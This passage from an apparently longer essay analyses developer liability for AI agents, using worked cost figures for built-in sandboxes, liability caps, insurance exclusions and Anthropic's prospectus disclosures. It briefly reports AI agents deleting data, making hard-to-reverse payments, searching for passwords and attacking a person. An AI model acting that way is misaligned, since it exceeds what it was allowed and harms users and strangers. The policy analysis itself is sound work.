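If the developer builds the sandbox in and nobody turns it off, the expected loss falls by $1,260 to $200. The users who would have set one up themselves also save $200 each, or $60 averaged over all users. Society therefore gains as long as building it in costs less than $1,320 per user.

The developer's own gain is its share of liability multiplied by $1,260. If it expects to pay a third of the losses, it will spend up to $420 on the sandbox. If its advice fully protects it from liability, it will spend nothing. The table shows which safeguards a developer would build at different shares of liability, if each were as effective as this sandbox.

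| Developer's share of losses | Most it will spend per user | $5 safeguard | $400 safeguard | $900 safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full shield) | $0 | No | No | No |
| 1% | $12.60 | Yes | No | No |
| One-third | $420 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 75% | $945 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a small share of the fault is enough to make a developer add cheap safeguards. A share of 0.4 percent justifies a $5 default setting, whereas the $900 safeguard requires 71 percent. Several companies already ship agents with a sandbox turned on, so that safeguard is probably affordable. The developer's exact share matters more for expensive work, such as redesigning an agent to do useful jobs without access to live systems.

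The compliance rate is a guess, and real figures vary with what researchers measure. If 90 percent of users followed the advice, that alone would reduce the expected loss to $380, and a developer who bears a third of the loss would spend up to $60 to build the sandbox in. If 30 percent followed the advice and a quarter of users switched off a built-in sandbox, the developer would spend up to $270.

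### Caps, labels and all-or-nothing defenses

A liability cap can shrink the developer's share to almost nothing. Take a user who pays $200 a month, and assume that courts enforce the cap and that the contract does not exclude the loss altogether. Under a cap of 12 months' fees, the developer pays $2,400 per accident. Under Anthropic's limit for previews, it would pay $1,000. Building in the sandbox lowers the chance of an accident by 1.26 percentage points, so the most the developer would spend is:

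- Finished product: 1.26% × $2,400 = $30.24
- Preview: 1.26% × $1,000 = $12.60

The ordinary cap reduces the incentive from $420 to $30.24, and the preview label removes only about $18 more. Under terms like OpenAI's, which exclude all liability for betas, the label would reduce the $30.24 to zero.

The incentive weakens further when victims don't sue. If only one user in four brought a claim, the uncapped $420 would fall to $105. Shavell (2008), in a shorter article also called *Liability for Accidents*, explains that damages would have to be four times the harm to make up for this. He also cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive, which helps explain why few people would sue over a day's lost work.

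Strangers have not agreed to a liability cap, and a default sandbox may protect them as well as the user. Suppose strangers suffer 20 percent of the expected losses and can recover all of that from the developer, while users can recover nothing. The developer would still spend up to $252 on the sandbox. Liability to strangers can therefore give the developer a reason to pay for a safeguard that also protects users who signed away their claims. That reason is missing where a precaution protects only users, as the sandbox around the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did, or where the economic loss rule bars the strangers' claims.

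A warning can make a safer design more expensive for the developer. Suppose the developer is strictly liable, but a user who skipped the recommended sandbox recovers nothing. If the developer only recommends the sandbox, it pays only for accidents among the 30 percent of users who complied, or $60 per user on average. If it builds the sandbox in, every user can recover, and it pays the full $200 per user, which is $140 more in damages. Dividing the loss between developer and user removes this problem if the developer bears at least 10 percent of the careless users' losses. A negligence rule also removes it, because a developer that builds in the sandbox is not careless and owes nothing.

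### The number of users, and losses too large to pay

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) describes another weakness of negligence law. A careful driver does not pay for the accidents that still happen, and so has no legal reason to drive less. Similarly, a developer that meets the standard of care can ignore the remaining $200 of expected loss per user, even if a million users bring the total to $200 million a year. Under strict liability, it would have to consider whether releasing the agent so widely was worth that cost.

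A preview can be a real precaution if it limits the number of users. With advice alone, an agent given to 500 testers has an expected loss of $730,000 a year, compared with $1.46 billion for the same agent given to a million people. A "research preview" that anyone can download lacks this protection because it doesn't limit the number of users, even though it carries the same label as the small trial.

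Shavell applies the same criticism to any behavior that courts find hard to assess, such as research and development. A jury can see that a sandbox was off, but it can hardly judge whether the developer should have spent another year learning why its agents search for passwords. Negligence law therefore does little to encourage that research.

Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what the developer could pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $1 million a year. It would refuse to spend $2 million a year to remove the danger. Shavell's possible remedies include safety regulation, minimum asset requirements and criminal liability. Limiting how far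 warnings reduce the company's liability would not help, because the company would owe more but could still lose only $10 billion.

### Arguments against developer liability

Users might become careless if developers always paid. In the example, a user who expected full compensation would have no financial reason to spend $200 on a sandbox. But courts can keep a defense based on the user's fault, as American states and the European directive do, and compensation rarely covers all the time and trouble of an accident. The objection is stronger when a user who could not afford to repay the developer hurts a stranger, because that user has little financial reason to protect other people.

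Liability could also delay useful agents. A developer that charges for its agent can add expected damages to the price, and customers who value the agent at more than the new price will still buy it. The developer of a free preview can't recover damages this way. Developers also have less reason to release an agent when they don't collect every benefit it brings to the public. Uncertainty about court decisions makes the delay worse, because companies may take excessive care when courts make mistakes about negligence, as Shavell notes. Developers would avoid much of the delay by starting with a small group of testers, since expected damages grow with the number of users. Some delay is desirable if releasing an agent sooner would do more harm than good.

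The threat of a large judgment would discourage volunteers from publishing open-source agents and would produce little compensation, because volunteers earn nothing from the agents and the judgment would exceed most volunteers' savings. It is better to hold a company liable when it builds the free code into a paid service, as the European directive does. However, if volunteers are exempt, somebody like Shambaugh may have nobody to sue.

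The objection about disclosure is the hardest to answer. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation", because a company that describes a danger creates evidence that it foresaw the danger. They expect companies' lawyers to press for less openness. They also give the opposite argument, that AI companies can present their frequent warnings as proof of their efforts to protect people.

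A developer that hides a known danger also risks a failure-to-warn claim, and plaintiffs can usually obtain its internal messages. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behavior as foreseeable. The greater worry is that a developer might avoid running safety tests at all. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was useful to other developers, but it would also help someone suing Anthropic. Legislators could protect published safety tests with a narrow version of the rule that keeps most evidence of later repairs out of court. The developer would still be liable for a fault it found and did not fix.

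### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares must tell investors about the risks to its business, and Anthropic's prospectus shows how one developer assesses its contracts. Reuters saw the document in September 2026, and Anthropic filed it publicly on October 26. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing.

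Anthropic expects that customers and users could bring claims over agents that go rogue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company's agents may have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days, and that they could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic warns that its contractual liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against the resulting claims. It also considers two legal questions unsettled: whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else, and when they legally bind the person who deployed it.

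So Anthropic does not treat its terms as full protection from liability. In the worked example, this would give it some reason to pay for safeguards. The prospectus does not include the share of losses Anthropic expects to bear. Companies also list risks liberally in prospectuses, because investors who were warned have a harder time suing when the share price falls.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make customers responsible for judging whether output suits their purpose. This rule works better for a draft letter than for an agent that runs for days.

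Regulators have not settled the question either. Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that developers or the users who instruct the agents would be liable. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

Anthropic's corporate form gives it a further incentive to invest in safety. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The owner of the web shop would be one of those people, but Delaware law lets only stockholders enforce this duty. Anthropic also faces commercial pressure that works against this incentive. Mills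 (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

### What insurers do to the incentive

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a developer's reasons to take care. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe precautions charges a premium equal to the expected damages. A developer with a one-third share would pay about $487 per user if it only gave advice and $67 if it built in the sandbox. The $420 discount would equal what the developer would save in damages without insurance. If the insurer cannot observe precautions, it will usually sell only partial cover, which leaves the developer some reason to be careful.

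Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. A general liability exclusion could leave a business uninsured for an injury that its AI agent caused. It would make less difference for deleted files, since standard general liability policies already don't count electronic data as covered property.

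An insurance exclusion makes a business with substantial assets bear its own AI losses, which gives it more reason to demand a built-in sandbox or an indemnity from the developer. Those demands would affect the developer's sales. A small clinic may instead go without cover and then be unable to pay an injured patient. That would affect the developer only in places where the patient can collect the clinic's share of the damages from the developer.

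Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such a shortfall would be the judgment-proof problem on a larger scale. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has disclosed uncapped indemnities. The settlement did not involve agents, but it shows that even without a catastrophe, an AI developer can owe more than its insurers will pay.

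### Why safeguards moved from advice to default

Several companies have replaced advice with a built-in safeguard or, in Tesla's case, stopped using a name that undercut its warnings. Most of these changes followed public complaints or obviously benefited customers. If liability had been the main cause, they should have followed lawsuits or new legal rules.

| Change | Sign that customers or reputation mattered | Sign that legal pressure mattered |
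|---|---|---|
| Replit separated test and live databases (2025) | Change came within days of Lemkin's public complaint | No reported lawsuit |
| Railway delayed deletions through its API (2026) | Change came about a week after PocketOS's loss | Crane had contacted lawyers |
| Cursor made Auto-review, which uses a sandbox, the default (2026) | Cursor had promoted sandboxing as a way to reduce interruptions | Crane had contacted lawyers |
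| Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code (2026) | Users were tired of permission requests | None that Anthropic mentioned |
| Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in California marketing (2026) | Little | Regulator had threatened its sales license; jury had awarded $243 million |

Tesla's change is the clearest response to legal pressure, but that pressure came from a regulator that had begun its case three years before the verdict. Railway and Cursor faced a possible lawsuit and bad publicity at the same time, so the order of events can't distinguish their effects. Liability may also have influenced a change without the public knowing, if a company's lawyers recommended it and its engineers then announced it as a convenience.

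Anthropic warns investors that safety measures which lag behind its models could lead to safety incidents, reputational harm and regulatory intervention, according to Ortutay. Nolan reports that it also fears its dispute with the Pentagon will make customers delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. That dispute is about military uses of AI, but customers could make the same demands after an accident with an agent. Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at another AI company could affect its own business. When competitors share the reputational damage from an accident, the company responsible bears only part of it, so reputation alone gives companies too little reason to prevent accidents.

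Market pressure also protects customers better than strangers. Shavell explains that if customers know a product's risks perfectly, they will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the maker the right incentive even without liability. A specific warning helps more than a preview label, because a buyer who knew about the 2 percent chance of losing $100,000 would want a lower price or a sandbox. Strangers have no purchases to withhold. Lemkin's complaint reached a company that wanted to keep its users, whereas the web shop's owner could threaten the developer only with publicity or a lawsuit. Contract terms therefore weaken liability mostly for customers, who can apply some market pressure, while the economic loss rule weakens it for strangers, who need it more.

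The European directive will soon make it easier to test how liability affects safety investment, because developers cannot use their terms to escape consumers' claims under it. If developers turn sandboxes on for European consumers but leave them off for Americans, liability will be the most likely explanation, at least until December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on secure defaults takes effect and could also explain the difference. If a developer ships the same safer version everywhere, this comparison won't show the effect of liability, even if European law caused the change.
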